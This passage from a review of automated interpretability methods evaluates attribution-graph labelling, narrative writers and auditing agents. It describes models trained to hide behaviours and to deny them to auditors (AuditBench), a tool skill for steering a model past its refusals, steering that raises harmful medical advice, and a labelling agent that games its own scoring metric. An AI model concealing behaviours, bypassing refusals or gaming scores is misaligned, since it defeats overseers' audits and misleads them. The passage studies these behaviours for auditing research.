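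ADAG assigns every neuron in the circuit to a labelled group, including neurons that nobody could interpret. Patel and colleagues instead had GPT-5 mini group the neurons and allowed it to leave some out. On graphs of Gemma-2-2B that they built with ADAG's code, it grouped only 21.6% of the neurons, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features for the same prompts. They suggest that many single neurons don't correspond to a clear concept.

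### Proposing descriptions and scoring them

ADAG averages the two lists over each group's neurons, and language models then describe the averages. A version of Llama 8B describes the input attributions. Transluce, a research lab where Arora and colleagues work, had trained it for the task. It receives the prompts with the most influential tokens highlighted. Claude Haiku 4.5 describes the output contributions and receives the candidate next tokens with scores from −10 to 10. Each model writes several candidate descriptions.

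A second model, the *simulator*, then predicts the scores from a candidate description and the same prompts. Given the description "promotes Texas and cities in Texas", it should predict a high score for "Austin" and a score near zero for "Boston". ADAG keeps the candidate whose predicted scores have the highest correlation with the actual scores. Bills and colleagues used the same idea for single neurons in 2023. Finally, Claude Opus 4.6 reads the selected descriptions of all the groups and writes the short labels.

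This is a meaningful test because a vague description gives the simulator little information. Arora and colleagues compared ADAG's descriptions with a person's on eight groups that people had put together by hand for the Dallas prompt. One expert described each group from the same evidence, and the simulators scored both sets of descriptions.

| Group | Input, human | Input, automatic | Output, human | Output, automatic |
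|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| capital | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| location | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| state | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| say a location | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

The expert's input descriptions scored 0.779 on average, and the automatic ones scored 0.774. For output descriptions, the expert's averaged 0.648 and the automatic ones 0.812. Arora and colleagues conclude that the automatic descriptions are about as good as the expert's for input and "vastly better" for output, but the second conclusion is too strong.

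ADAG's description was the best of 20 candidates, chosen by the same measure used to compare it with the expert's, while the expert apparently submitted one per group. In a separate test on input descriptions, increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 20 brought substantial gains by itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the output descriptions and also simulated from them, so phrasing that suits Haiku had an advantage. The correlation covers the same prompts from which the descriptions came, so it doesn't show how well they would work on new ones.

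The averages also don't show that the expert did better on input for all three "say" groups, by a wide margin for "say Austin". These groups are nearest the answer, and a written account of the Dallas prompt would have to end with one of them.

### From descriptions to labels

Some of the winning descriptions are barely readable. The input description for one group begins "mustacheardownloader: requests specific location names or cities in states". Its output description is sensible, since the group promotes "North" where North Carolina is a plausible answer. Opus 4.6 labelled the group "North Carolina", and a reader who sees only this label can't tell that the input description behind it was close to nonsense.

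The labels are also unstable. Arora and colleagues print two lists of labels for what appear to be the same 64 groups, and many of the names differ. (The notation "not[…]" marks a group that suppresses something.)

| Group | One list | The other list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | not[factual city answers] | not[Phoenix Arizona] |
| 32 | not[two-word city capitals] | not[western capitals] |
| 39 | small state names | Delaware Wyoming |
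| 59 | not[southern capitals] | not[major capitals] |

An account that used the first name for group 8 would describe the group as inhibiting factual answers in general, while one that used the second would describe it as related to Arizona.

The instructions to Opus 4.6 probably contribute to this. The model is told to write distinctive labels that mention concrete entities, which favours a striking example over an accurate generalization. It is also told not to use a list of "vague" words that includes "recall", "lookup" and "mapping". Those words can be empty, but a writer would need them to describe what a step does rather than what it is about.

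### Testing the labels by steering

Arora and colleagues then checked the groups by setting all the neurons in one group to zero and recording the new answer. On the Dallas prompt, Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%.

| Group removed | Result |
|---|---|
| capital city first token | Texas 93.4% |
| Dallas Texas | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| not[southern capitals] | Austin 98.4% |

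All three results fit the labels. Without the group that promotes capitals, Llama names the state, and without the Dallas group it is much less certain which state the question is about. The third change more than doubled the odds of "Austin", from about 28 to 1 to about 62 to 1, although its probability rose only slightly because it was already close to 100%.

Of the 25 groups that Arora and colleagues removed on this prompt, 22 had little effect, leaving the probability of "Austin" between 94% and 99%. Several of those 22 have labels such as "Iowa Cedar Rapids" and "Hawaii Hilo". A writer model that treated every labelled group as a step would have to include Hawaii in its explanation of a prompt about Dallas.

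A better test of the labels uses a prompt that Llama tends to answer with "Georgia" instead of the correct "Atlanta". Arora and colleagues removed 20 groups one at a time. Only removing the group labelled "state name bias" made "Atlanta" the top answer, which a reader could have predicted from the labels alone.

The labels were less accurate on Qwen3 32B, a larger open model from Alibaba. Removing a group labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" cut the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1%. In their text, Arora and colleagues describe this group as covering capitals broadly, which fits the result, but the label suggests capitals that begin with S.

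They also ran ADAG on all 10,000 two-digit addition problems, with 256 groups, and looked closely at 18 + 24. Labels such as "sums near 42" come closer to describing a mechanism than the "plus sign" and "digit tokens" that GPT-5 mini produced for Patel and colleagues. One likely reason is that ADAG describes neurons from their behaviour across all the sums rather than from general texts. The "sums near 42" label is incomplete, because a plot of the group's activity shows that it also responds to sums around 140. Neither removing nor doubling any single group changed the top answer from 42. The groups may compensate for one another, but the result gives the labels little causal support.

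In one case, steering seems to contradict the group's label, "first operand echo". For most groups, removing the group leaves Llama with a 6% to 9% probability of giving the wrong answer "18", which repeats the first number. If the "first operand echo" group promoted such repetition, removing it should make "18" less likely. But removing it raised the probability to 24.4%, and doubling its activity cut the probability to 0.3%.

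The last case concerns a prompt that can get Llama to give harmful medical advice. Arora and colleagues traced about 150 variants of it, sorted the neurons into 20 groups, and generated 50 responses for each change to a group. With no change, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 28% of the responses harmful. Adjusting either of two groups raised the rate to around 90%. The label fits one of these groups, since it refers to a safety redirect and removing the group made harmful answers more common. Other labels suggest the opposite of their group's effect. Doubling a group called "safety refusal trigger" raised the rate to 66%, and removing one called "medication safety deflection" lowered it to zero.

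ADAG produces a diagram of labelled boxes, joined by the 50 strongest connections between groups. Opus 4.6 writes the labels without being given the connections, and no model describes the connections in words, so readers have to work out for themselves how "Dallas Texas" leads to "capital city first token". The advantage is that each description implies predictions that can be tested and found wrong. ADAG also needs little enough compute to run at scale. Tracing the 10,000 addition problems took about six hours on four GPUs.

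### ELIA's narratives

ELIA produces a connected narrative. Eidt and Feldhus (2026) demonstrated the system in March 2026 at EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics. Qwen2.5-VL-72B uses an image of the graph and its text summary to describe what happens in the early, middle and late layers of OLMo-2. Eidt and Feldhus run Qwen at a low temperature with a fixed random seed, so the same graph gives nearly the same text each time, though that text can still be wrong.

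ELIA's explanations are based on a coarse graph. Its transcoder has 512 features per layer, while OLMo-2 7B's internal state has 4,096 dimensions. Transcoders normally have many more features than the state has dimensions. Eidt and Feldhus trained this one for 1,500 steps on batches of 16 texts. Its features tend to get broad labels such as "country-related terms", which the writer model can interpret in many ways.

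ELIA checks each narrative in two stages. Qwen2.5-VL-72B first processes the narrative it wrote and lists every factual claim it classifies as verifiable. A program then compares these claims with the data behind the graph. It can look up directly whether layer 12 had the highest activation, whether a feature with a given label was active in layer 10, or whether one feature feeds another. For more abstract claims, such as "early layers handle syntax", Qwen2.5-VL-72B judges whether the claim is plausible given the data. The user sees each claim marked as verified or contradicted, with the evidence.

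| Narrative about | Claims verified | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The whole circuit | 45 of 46 | 97.8% |
| One feature and its connections | 132 of 137 | 96.4% |
| A single feature | 120 of 125 | 96.0% |

Eidt and Feldhus write that the circuit narratives get "uniformly perfect scores" on the benchmark prompts, but their table shows that 11 of the 308 claims failed. The difference is small, and the table is the better source to cite.

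The table's figures, which Eidt and Feldhus call faithfulness scores, measure only how well the narrative matches the graph and its labels, not how well it matches OLMo-2. If a language model has wrongly labelled a feature "country names", a narrative that reports an active "country names" feature will still pass, because the program finds the same words in the data. The checker also misses any errors in the transcoder.

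The abstract claims are more of a problem, because the writer model is also the judge. Eidt and Feldhus try to reduce the risk of circularity with fixed rules, lists of accepted synonyms and a temperature of zero. These make the judge more consistent, but they don't give it independent evidence to check the claims against. In a published example, it approved a description of the late layers as a "decision-making hub" because late layers in general combine information into an output. It also accepted high activation as a sign of the model's confidence, on the same general principle. Both claims would pass for almost any graph, so their approval isn't evidence that they are true of this one.

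The scores also don't reflect omissions. The checker counts only claims that appear in the narrative, and the writer model decides which of those to extract. A narrative could correctly describe only one of two equally strong routes and still score 100%.

Eidt and Feldhus found that removing the features and paths highlighted in their graphs changed OLMo-2's output probabilities far more than removing random ones. This is good evidence, from OLMo-2 itself, that the graphs include parts of the model that matter. But none of these interventions tests a statement in a narrative, such as the claim that a feature in layer 10 identifies countries.

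### Did the narratives help people?

Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA on 18 undergraduate computer science students, most of them novices or intermediates with language models. Each student used three pages of the application, one of which showed circuits, and answered three multiple-choice questions per page. Novices averaged 0.95 correct, intermediates 0.98 and experts 1.00. Experience and score had a correlation of 0.30, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that the AI-written explanations helped close the gap between novices and experts.

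The study can't support that conclusion, because it describes no condition in which students used the pages without the narratives. All the students appear to have had the charts, the interactive tools and the text. They also often asked the facilitator for context. Any of these could explain the high scores, and so could easy questions. Novices averaged 0.95 on nine questions each, or fewer than one wrong answer per person, which left almost no room for experts to do better.

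The lack of a significant correlation is also only weak evidence that experience doesn't matter. With 18 people, an observed correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7, so experience could still matter a great deal.

The students' comments are more informative. Many found the main circuit graph overwhelming and preferred the view that isolates one feature and its connections. They also asked for more summaries and guidance, so they seem to have wanted text of this kind. Testing whether the text improved their understanding would require a comparison with students who saw the same graphs without it, and testing whether it misled them would also require questions about cases where the text is wrong.

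## How does an agent investigate a graph before it answers?

An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, unlike the writer model in a fixed pipeline. It requests information, reads the result and decides what to request next, until it answers. When Patel and colleagues screened 1,000 graphs, GPT-5.4 could flag the river features in one of them as a sign of planning but could not follow this up. An agent could look up which features the river groups feed, remove those groups from Gemma, and check whether "Fork" was still the likely next word.

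So an agent can in principle gather evidence for all five kinds of claim in an account. How well agents do this in practice is much less certain. The most direct evidence comes from one workshop paper, and most of the rest is about agents that examine something other than attribution graphs.

### From the output backwards

People who read graphs by hand often start at the output and work backward. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes a 14-turn conversation in which a model first refused, then complied, then produced broken text. The researchers started from the broken text, followed the most significant edges back through the earlier turns, and grouped features with similar meanings. The chain led through a feature for adversarial prompts to features for AI safety, nuclear weapons and domination. But in another trace, strong edges led from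 a node for repetition to features such as "chemical compound names" and "JSON", which had no coherent causal relationship to the output.

An agent can make the same walk with tools. Designs differ, but a full investigation has about eight steps:

1. The agent receives a question, such as "Did the model work out the state before naming the capital?", along with the prompt and the target model's output.
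2. It goes to the node for that output token.
3. It calls a tool that returns the strongest edges into the node. If the tool returns five edges, the agent doesn't learn of the sixth unless it asks for more.
4. It reads the labels of the features at the other end of those edges. If a label is vague, it can fetch the texts on which the feature is active.
5. It chooses one branch to follow and leaves the others for later, or for good. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat from the new node. Each repetition is one *hop*.
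6. It forms a hypothesis, such as "Dallas affects the answer only by way of Texas".
7. It intervenes on the target model and compares the result with what the hypothesis predicts.
8. It writes the account or, if the prediction failed, revises the hypothesis and returns to an earlier step.

Some agents have other tools for step 7. For instance, the agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) can inspect attention patterns and patch activations (copy them from one run into another).

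Step 5 is hard to avoid because the number of possible routes grows quickly with each hop. If every node has three strong inputs, there are 3⁶ = 729 routes of six hops, and no agent will read them all.

### An invented trace

The trace below is invented, including its numbers. An agent has to explain why a target model completes the Dallas prompt with "Austin", which has a score of 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the target model responds to interventions exactly as the graph predicts. (Real models often don't.)

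| Step | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetches the inputs of "Austin" | "say a capital" 4, "Texas" 3, "Dallas" 2, an error node 1 |
| 2 | Follows the strongest edge and fetches the inputs of "say a capital" | The word "capital" supplies all of it |
| 3 | Removes "say a capital" | "Austin" falls from 10 to 6 |
| 4 | Restores it, takes the next branch and fetches the inputs of "Texas" | "Dallas" supplies all of it |
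| 5 | Removes "Texas" | "Austin" falls from 10 to 7 |
| 6 | Removes "Dallas" as well | "Austin" falls from 7 to 5 |

After step 5, the agent hypothesizes that Dallas affects the answer only through Texas. If that were true, removing "Dallas" in step 6 would change nothing, because "Texas" is already gone. The score drops by 2, so the agent revises its hypothesis to include the direct route, which was already in the results of step 1.

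The account depends on when the agent stops:

| Stopping rule | Stops after | The account | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intervention has supported one path | Step 3 | The word "capital" makes the model name a capital | 40% |
| The paths cover more than half of the score | Step 5 | The same, and Dallas leads to Texas, which leads to Austin | 70% |
| The paths cover at least 80% of the score | Step 6 | The same, and Dallas also feeds Austin directly | 90% |

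All three accounts are true but incomplete, and each is supported by a successful experiment. The first doesn't mention Texas, so it can't explain why the model said "Austin" and not "Sacramento". The intervention in step 3 confirmed that one path matters but gave no information about the paths the agent hadn't visited. No stopping rule could get this agent to 100%, because the last 10% comes from an error node.

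An agent can also go wrong in choosing which branch to follow. The strongest single edge leads back to the word "capital", which contributes 4, but "Dallas" contributes 5 in total, 3 through "Texas" and 2 directly. An agent that ranks single edges would therefore wrongly name "capital" as the most important word. It could avoid this mistake by ranking nodes by indirect influence.

An agent that follows only the strongest edge at each hop misses more of the computation as the path gets longer. Suppose that edge always supplies half of the receiving node's input. A path of four hops then carries 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of what reaches the output.

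### Circuit Oracle

*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, ICML 2026 workshops) presents a system of several agents that answers questions about a target model, such as "Is this prediction driven by spurious features?", by moving through the model's attribution graph over multiple hops. Starting from a question gives the agents some basis for choosing one branch over another, whereas ADAG and ELIA produce the same kind of description whatever the reader wants to know.

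The system handles each type of task through a *skill*, which consists of written instructions and tools for that task. One such tool steers transcoder features in the target model. Adding a type of task requires writing a new skill but not training the agents.

Tan and colleagues tested three skills. The first was detecting spurious features in "probe circuits". A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, for example to recognise toxic text. A spurious feature is an irrelevant cue that the probe has learned to rely on because the cue happened to appear alongside toxic text in the training data. The second skill was extracting hidden knowledge from "taboo" models, which are fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The third was using interventions to get around a model's refusals.

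The paper reports that Circuit Oracle's performance on all three tasks is "comparable to or exceeds" that of methods designed for each task alone. The abstract contains no scores, and it doesn't name the baselines, the target models, the roles of the individual agents or the language model behind them. "Comparable" could mean slightly worse as well as equal. Leaving out the language model's name is also a serious gap, since a stronger model might do much better with the same graph.

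The tasks are a sensible choice because anyone can check the answers, such as whether an agent has named the right secret word. But if a feature labelled "moon" appears near the output of a taboo model, an agent can correctly guess "moon" without understanding how that feature affects anything. Success on this task shows that the agents can find information in a graph, but it is only weak evidence that they would correctly describe the steps the target model took to produce its output.

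### Would the same agent do as well without the graph?

The baselines for Circuit Oracle don't use the attribution graph, but they also differ from its agents in other ways. A general-purpose agent can plan, retry and combine clues, which a specialised method usually can't. A taboo model gives hints in its ordinary replies, so an agent that only chatted with it might guess many of the words. To measure the value of the graph, researchers would have to run the same agents with the same instructions and budget, removing only the tools that read the graph. Tan and colleagues report no such test in their abstract.

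In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran comparisons of this kind for other tools. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and then trained them not to confess. The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target model and had one extra tool in most configurations. After generating 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if a language model judged that any of them matched the hidden behaviour. They ran each configuration 16 times on every target model, or 896 times in all.

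| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the target write the user's next message, likewise | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's reply, likewise | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work without access to the model's internals. Two tools that do look inside the model, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) and the logit lens, brought little benefit on any type of target. An SAE is similar to a transcoder but learns to reproduce a layer's activations instead of imitating the computation of an MLP layer. The logit lens converts activations from the middle of the model into a prediction of the next token.

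Internal tools did help on the easiest targets. The five tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the target model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. With the same weaker training, the rate rose from 33.5% to 34.4% when the target had learned from example conversations. With the stronger training, the agent did worse with the internal tools than without them, by an average of 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points for the two ways of learning the behaviour.

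Sheshadri and colleagues studied why a tool can reveal relevant evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly uses the tool, as with plain text completion, which it never called in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Sometimes the tool distracts the agent. When the agent read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target model about a third as often as it did without them, and in half of those runs it used some of its questions to pursue ideas that came from Petri.

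The third problem, probably the most relevant to attribution graphs, is turning evidence into a hypothesis. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers. The SAE found a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is about as good a clue as a feature label can give, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Labels did help in another case, where the SAE showed the agent features about AI governance and regulation. The agent detected a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without the SAE. Some tools that don't look inside the model still did better, with 15 of 16.

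None of the tools in this study was an attribution graph, so the results apply only partly to graphs. A graph ranks features by their influence on one particular output, which should reduce the noise an agent has to read through. The SAE tool, by contrast, collected features from 50 general prompts, and the researchers had to filter its output heavily before the agent could use it. But a graph might not have helped the agents that saw the programming feature and didn't know what it meant. The agents were also looking for a habit that shows up across many conversations, while a graph covers a single prompt.

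Some evidence also favours internal tools. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Julian Minder and others, in which an agent that compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. But fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves traces that are unusually easy to read. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so stronger models may not have the same difficulties. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that preparing tools carefully may matter less as agents improve.

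Laboratories could use agents of this kind to check new models before release, and several of the people behind *AuditBench* work at Anthropic. In the system card for its commercial model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that it experimented with attribution graphs as part of the alignment assessment. This isn't evidence that agents read the graphs, because Anthropic's researchers have been reading such graphs by hand since 2025.

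### Investigating a single feature

Every hop in a graph depends on a label, and agents can investigate labels too. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared such an agent with Delphi in a project from the autumn of 2025, which they describe on the forum LessWrong. Delphi, a widely used program from the research group EleutherAI, labels a feature in one pass from texts on which the feature is active.

They first checked Delphi's labels for 50 SAE features of Gemma-2-2B by hand and judged 19 (38%) faulty. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the text that activates the feature, although the feature's real role seemed to be promoting a certain next word. Two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or far too long.

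The agent had a tool for each of these faults. It could fetch texts on which a feature is only weakly active, look up the words the feature promotes, and steer the model to see what changes. Its most useful tool tested a hypothesis on new sentences, including some meant to disprove it. One feature seemed to respond to the word "video", so the agent wrote sentences about music videos. The feature stayed inactive and turned out to be about recorded evidence. Parkhamchuk and Payne considered letting the agent write its own code in a programming notebook, but chose separate tools because these cost less and leave a record that is easier to read and debug.

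Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the automatic explanations and also did the scoring. It used each explanation to predict which sentences activate the feature in the *detection* test, and which tokens do in the *fuzzing* test. A third score used text embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. The table gives average scores for 27 features, with human experts' explanations for comparison.

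| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 features |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 features |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 feature |

In their summary, Parkhamchuk and Payne compare 58% for the experts with 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. The 58% is the experts' detection score alone, while the other two figures are averages over all three tests. The experts' average is 67.6%, so they did badly, but less badly than the summary suggests.

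An explanation scores well on these tests if Haiku can apply it easily, which doesn't always make it the most accurate one. The experts' lower scores therefore don't show that people understand features less well than Haiku does. One expert wrote that a feature responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". This explanation got 59% on detection, while Delphi's, "The phrase 'so far'", got 97.5%. The experts also tried to cover the weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of the total and are much messier, and the resulting qualifications seem to have made their explanations harder for the scoring model to apply.

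The agent had the same incentive, because it could call the scoring tool while it worked. For one feature, it ran five rounds of tests on four theories, then rephrased its explanation 45 times in pursuit of a 2% improvement without investigating further. In several runs, it reached a correct explanation and then revised it into a worse one. It also tended to lose track of early findings over long runs, until the researchers gave it a tool for saving them. It rarely used steering, since correctly describing a feature's effect on the output doesn't raise a score based on what activates the feature. This could be a problem for graphs, where the features nearest the answer often promote a word. A simple script that tried several ways of explaining each feature and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both Delphi and the agent.

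*Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents*, also from ICML, reports a better result for agents. Its agent proposes competing hypotheses about a feature, tests them with targeted prompts and evaluates them on several measures. On Gemma-2 models, this improved on explanations written in one pass, though the abstract doesn't give the size of the improvement. The two results may be compatible, since different measures could reward the qualities that Haiku's scoring penalised. Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison covers only 27 features in one layer of one small model, so it can't settle whether agents explain features better in general.

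Cost limits how much of this checking an agent could do inside a graph. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. At that price, checking all 42 features in Patel and colleagues' Dallas graph would cost $16 to $71, and checking a graph of 585 features would cost $228 to $995. An agent on a normal budget would have to accept most labels unchecked and investigate only the few its account depends on most.

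## Why can an account be coherent and still lack evidence?

ELIA is a web application in which Qwen2.5-VL-72B describes graphs of OLMo-2. Its explanation of how OLMo-2 completes "The capital of France is" moves coherently from grammar to countries to "Paris". The features it mentions were active, and ELIA's checker approved all ten claims in the published example. But the evidence is mostly feature labels, and the same labels would support quite different explanations.

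### "The capital of France is", claim by claim

Eidt and Feldhus describe the circuit in three stages. In the early layers, features for "article usage" and "country-related information" process basic syntax and geographical context. In the middle layers, features for "country-related terms" link that context to specific terminology. In the late layers, the model combines this information, with high activation in features for "geographical knowledge" and "country-related phrases". Eidt and Feldhus call this a "systematic buildup from basic grammar to sophisticated geographical knowledge" and conclude that it explains how the model generates the answer.

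The labels hardly change from one stage to the next. Countries come up in all three, as "information", then "terms", then "phrases", and a phrase about countries isn't obviously more advanced than information about countries. The sense of progress comes from the verbs, which go from processing to linking to synthesizing.

| Claim | What the labels support | What else it would need |
|---|---|---|
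| Features for articles and countries are active in the early layers | The whole claim, if the labels are accurate | Texts on which the features are active, and texts on which they are not |
| These features process syntax and geographical context | Only that they are active | Edges to later features, and the effect of removing the early ones |
| Middle features link the context to specific terminology | Only that they are active | Edges from the early features to the middle ones |
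| Late layers synthesize the earlier information | Only that some late features are active | Edges into a late feature from several earlier groups, and an intervention on each group |
| The model builds up from grammar to geographical knowledge | Very little, since all three stages have country labels | Evidence that the grammatical features feed the geographical ones |
| This explains how the model generates the answer | Nothing | The share of the score for "Paris" that the named features account for |

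None of these labels mentions France or Paris. The same paragraph could describe "The capital of Italy is", so it can't explain why OLMo-2 answers "Paris" and not "Rome".

Qwen's own narrative is longer, and Eidt and Feldhus print it in an appendix with the result of each check. The narrative gives layer numbers, which make the build-up harder to defend.

| Stage in the narrative | Layers and labels |
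|---|---|
| Early | 4: country capitals; 7: article usage; 8: country-related phrases; 10: country-related terms |
| Middle | 19 and 20: country-related phrases; 21: article structures, geographical references |
| Late | 31: country names, country-related terms, geographical context, geographical references |

The label that best fits the question, "country capitals", belongs to the earliest layer on the list. Qwen's account describes this as early recognition of what the question is asking, though the feature might simply respond to the word "capital". Grammar features appear again in layer 21, long after the first country features, and the account explains this as the model constructing "more complex grammatical frameworks". Someone could cite the same list for the opposite account, in which OLMo-2 recognizes the question almost at once and uses later layers to work out the phrasing.

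The labels also appear in different layers in the summary and the narrative. "Country-related phrases" appear in the late layers in the summary, but in the early and middle layers in the narrative. "Country-related terms" appear in the middle layers in one text and in the early and late layers in the other. The two texts may describe different runs, or each may mention only some of the active features. In either case, the story is the same in both texts even though the labels are in different places.

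Eidt and Feldhus's interventions on OLMo-2 suggest that these features matter to the answer, but not that they work in the order the account gives.

### Where the extra order comes from

A feature in layer 21 of a language model doesn't have to use anything from a feature in layer 10. It may draw directly on the words of the prompt, or it may repeat what an earlier layer has already computed, like the seven Copenhagen features in a row that Ameisen and colleagues got from a per-layer transcoder. But the model runs through its layers in a fixed order, so any list of active features sorted by layer looks like a sequence of steps. A writer model that is given features in this order, as Qwen is, can easily describe a later feature as caused by an earlier one.

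Qwen also starts with a general assumption about what each group of layers does, and it uses this assumption when it checks its own narrative. Its justifications for nine of the ten claims appeal to a "general principle" about layers. For the claim that the late layers synthesize information, it also cites a "data point", but this is a sentence saying that such layers synthesize "accumulated abstractions", which reads like a general description rather than a measurement. The same assumption about layers is therefore both the claim and the evidence for it.

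No one knows how often writer models mistake layer order for reasoning order, and the diagnosis here is inferred from one published example. Researchers could measure this with little effort by giving the writer model the same labels with the layer numbers shuffled and checking whether it still describes a build-up.

Vague labels make this kind of storytelling easier, because a label such as "country-related terms" can stand for recognizing a word in one layer and for understanding its context in another. Narrow labels can also mislead if the prompts used to write them were all about the same thing. In the harmful-advice experiment of Arora and colleagues, every prompt was a variant of the same question about leftover pills, and Claude Opus 4.6 labelled one group of neurons "urgent medication reminders". Elsewhere in their paper, they call the same group "medical pronouns" and suspect that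 its role here is following instructions in general. If every prompt mentions pills, a general-purpose group will seem to be about pills. An account based on the label would then include a step about medication that might also occur in conversations unrelated to medicine. This is one documented case, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

A writer model's instructions can also push labels towards the prompt, which GPT-5 mini sees while it sorts features for Patel and colleagues. To prevent this, they instruct GPT-5 mini not to treat the prompt "as proof by itself" when it describes a feature, and to base group names on the feature descriptions. But another rule undermines these precautions. When features represent a sense of a word that the prompt doesn't require, GPT-5 mini must merge them into a group with a neutral name such as "capital (general)", and avoid names like "economic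 capital".

In the Dallas graph, the rule would apply to the feature labelled "capital (economics)". From that label, a reader can at least tell that something apparently unrelated to geography was active. Relabelling it "capital (general)" would hide this and make the feature seem closely related to "say a capital".

Patel and colleagues did measure one effect of tidying up. On the 15 human-annotated graphs, with every feature included, the results before and after GPT-5 mini's final clean-up pass were:

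| | Before the final pass | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Groups per graph | 11.1 | 8.3 |
| Features in groups | 250.1 | 207.5 |
| Feature detection | 92.3% | 93.4% |
| Text detection | 82.1% | 83.2% |

The final pass removes a quarter of the groups, and the scores barely change. In Patel and colleagues' figures, the feature detection score fell in two of the five settings, when GPT-5 mini sorted only the top 50 or the top 200 features, although they describe the gain as small but consistent across settings. The scores measure only coherence, so we can't tell from them whether the final pass removed noise or a working part of the computation. Either way, an account based on 8 groups will be easier to follow than one based on 11.

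The instructions give "containment verb" as an example of a grammatical group to dissolve, with an exception for words central to the prompt's reasoning. This group could matter for the Dallas prompt, because "containing" helps make "the capital of the state containing Dallas" a two-step question. The fixed rules of Birardi and Paulo keep a group called "(containing) related" for the same prompt. Whether an account mentions this relation may therefore depend on the wording of an instruction rather than on anything in the target model.

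### An agent that knew the circuit already

A writer model can also fill gaps with what it already knows or can guess about how the task works. The most direct evidence comes from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, a March 2026 preprint that studies MLP layers and *attention heads* rather than attribution graphs or transcoder features. Attention heads are the units that make up an attention layer, and each has its own pattern of which earlier tokens it draws on. The researchers had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 work out what each component does in six circuits that other people had already found and explained.

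| Task | Example | Target model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (Mary) | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Names | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Years | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" (any ending above 32) | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Acronyms | "Chief Executive Officer", then "CE" (O) | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
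| Colours | What colour is the pencil, given a list of coloured objects? | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Boxes | What does Box F contain, given a list of boxes and objects? | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent studies one component at a time. It starts with 20 prompts and some initial results, then repeatedly analyses the latest results, proposes several hypotheses and chooses the next experiments. It can apply the logit lens to a component's output, see which earlier tokens a head attends to, and list the tokens in a prompt by position. It can also patch in a component's output from a different prompt and measure how the prediction changes, and its instructions require this test.

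Once the agent considers a hypothesis proven, it writes a description of the component. Opus 4.1 then groups all the components of a circuit by these descriptions, without running more experiments.

The agent designed sensible experiments. On the name task, it tried sentences with verbs other than "gave", sentences in which both people act, and one in which a company sends a proposal to a client. Altogether it made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds for each analysis of a component.

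For comparison, the researchers gave Opus 4.1 a fixed set of results from the same kinds of experiment, with the patching prompts chosen at random, and had it describe each component in a single pass. GPT-5 then paired each description from both systems with one of the published descriptions for that circuit. The agent did about as well as the single-pass system. Both were competitive, but neither consistently matched the human explanations.

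The researchers still see an advantage in the agent because it can refine a hypothesis and test whether it generalizes, which a comparison of final answers does not measure. The matching is also coarse, since GPT-5 chooses among only two to seven published descriptions, and on the year task random choices would be right half the time. A vague description can match as well as a carefully tested one. Both systems may also have taken part of the answer from what Opus 4.1 had read in training.

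### Recall and good guesses

The name task, from a 2022 paper by Kevin Wang and others, is one of the best-known examples in the field. The researchers gave Opus 4.1 the circuit's name and one example prompt, with no experiments or web access, and asked it about the circuit. Its printed answer assigns 16 of the 18 heads to their published roles, by layer and head number. It omits the other two and wrongly adds two heads to one of the groups. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

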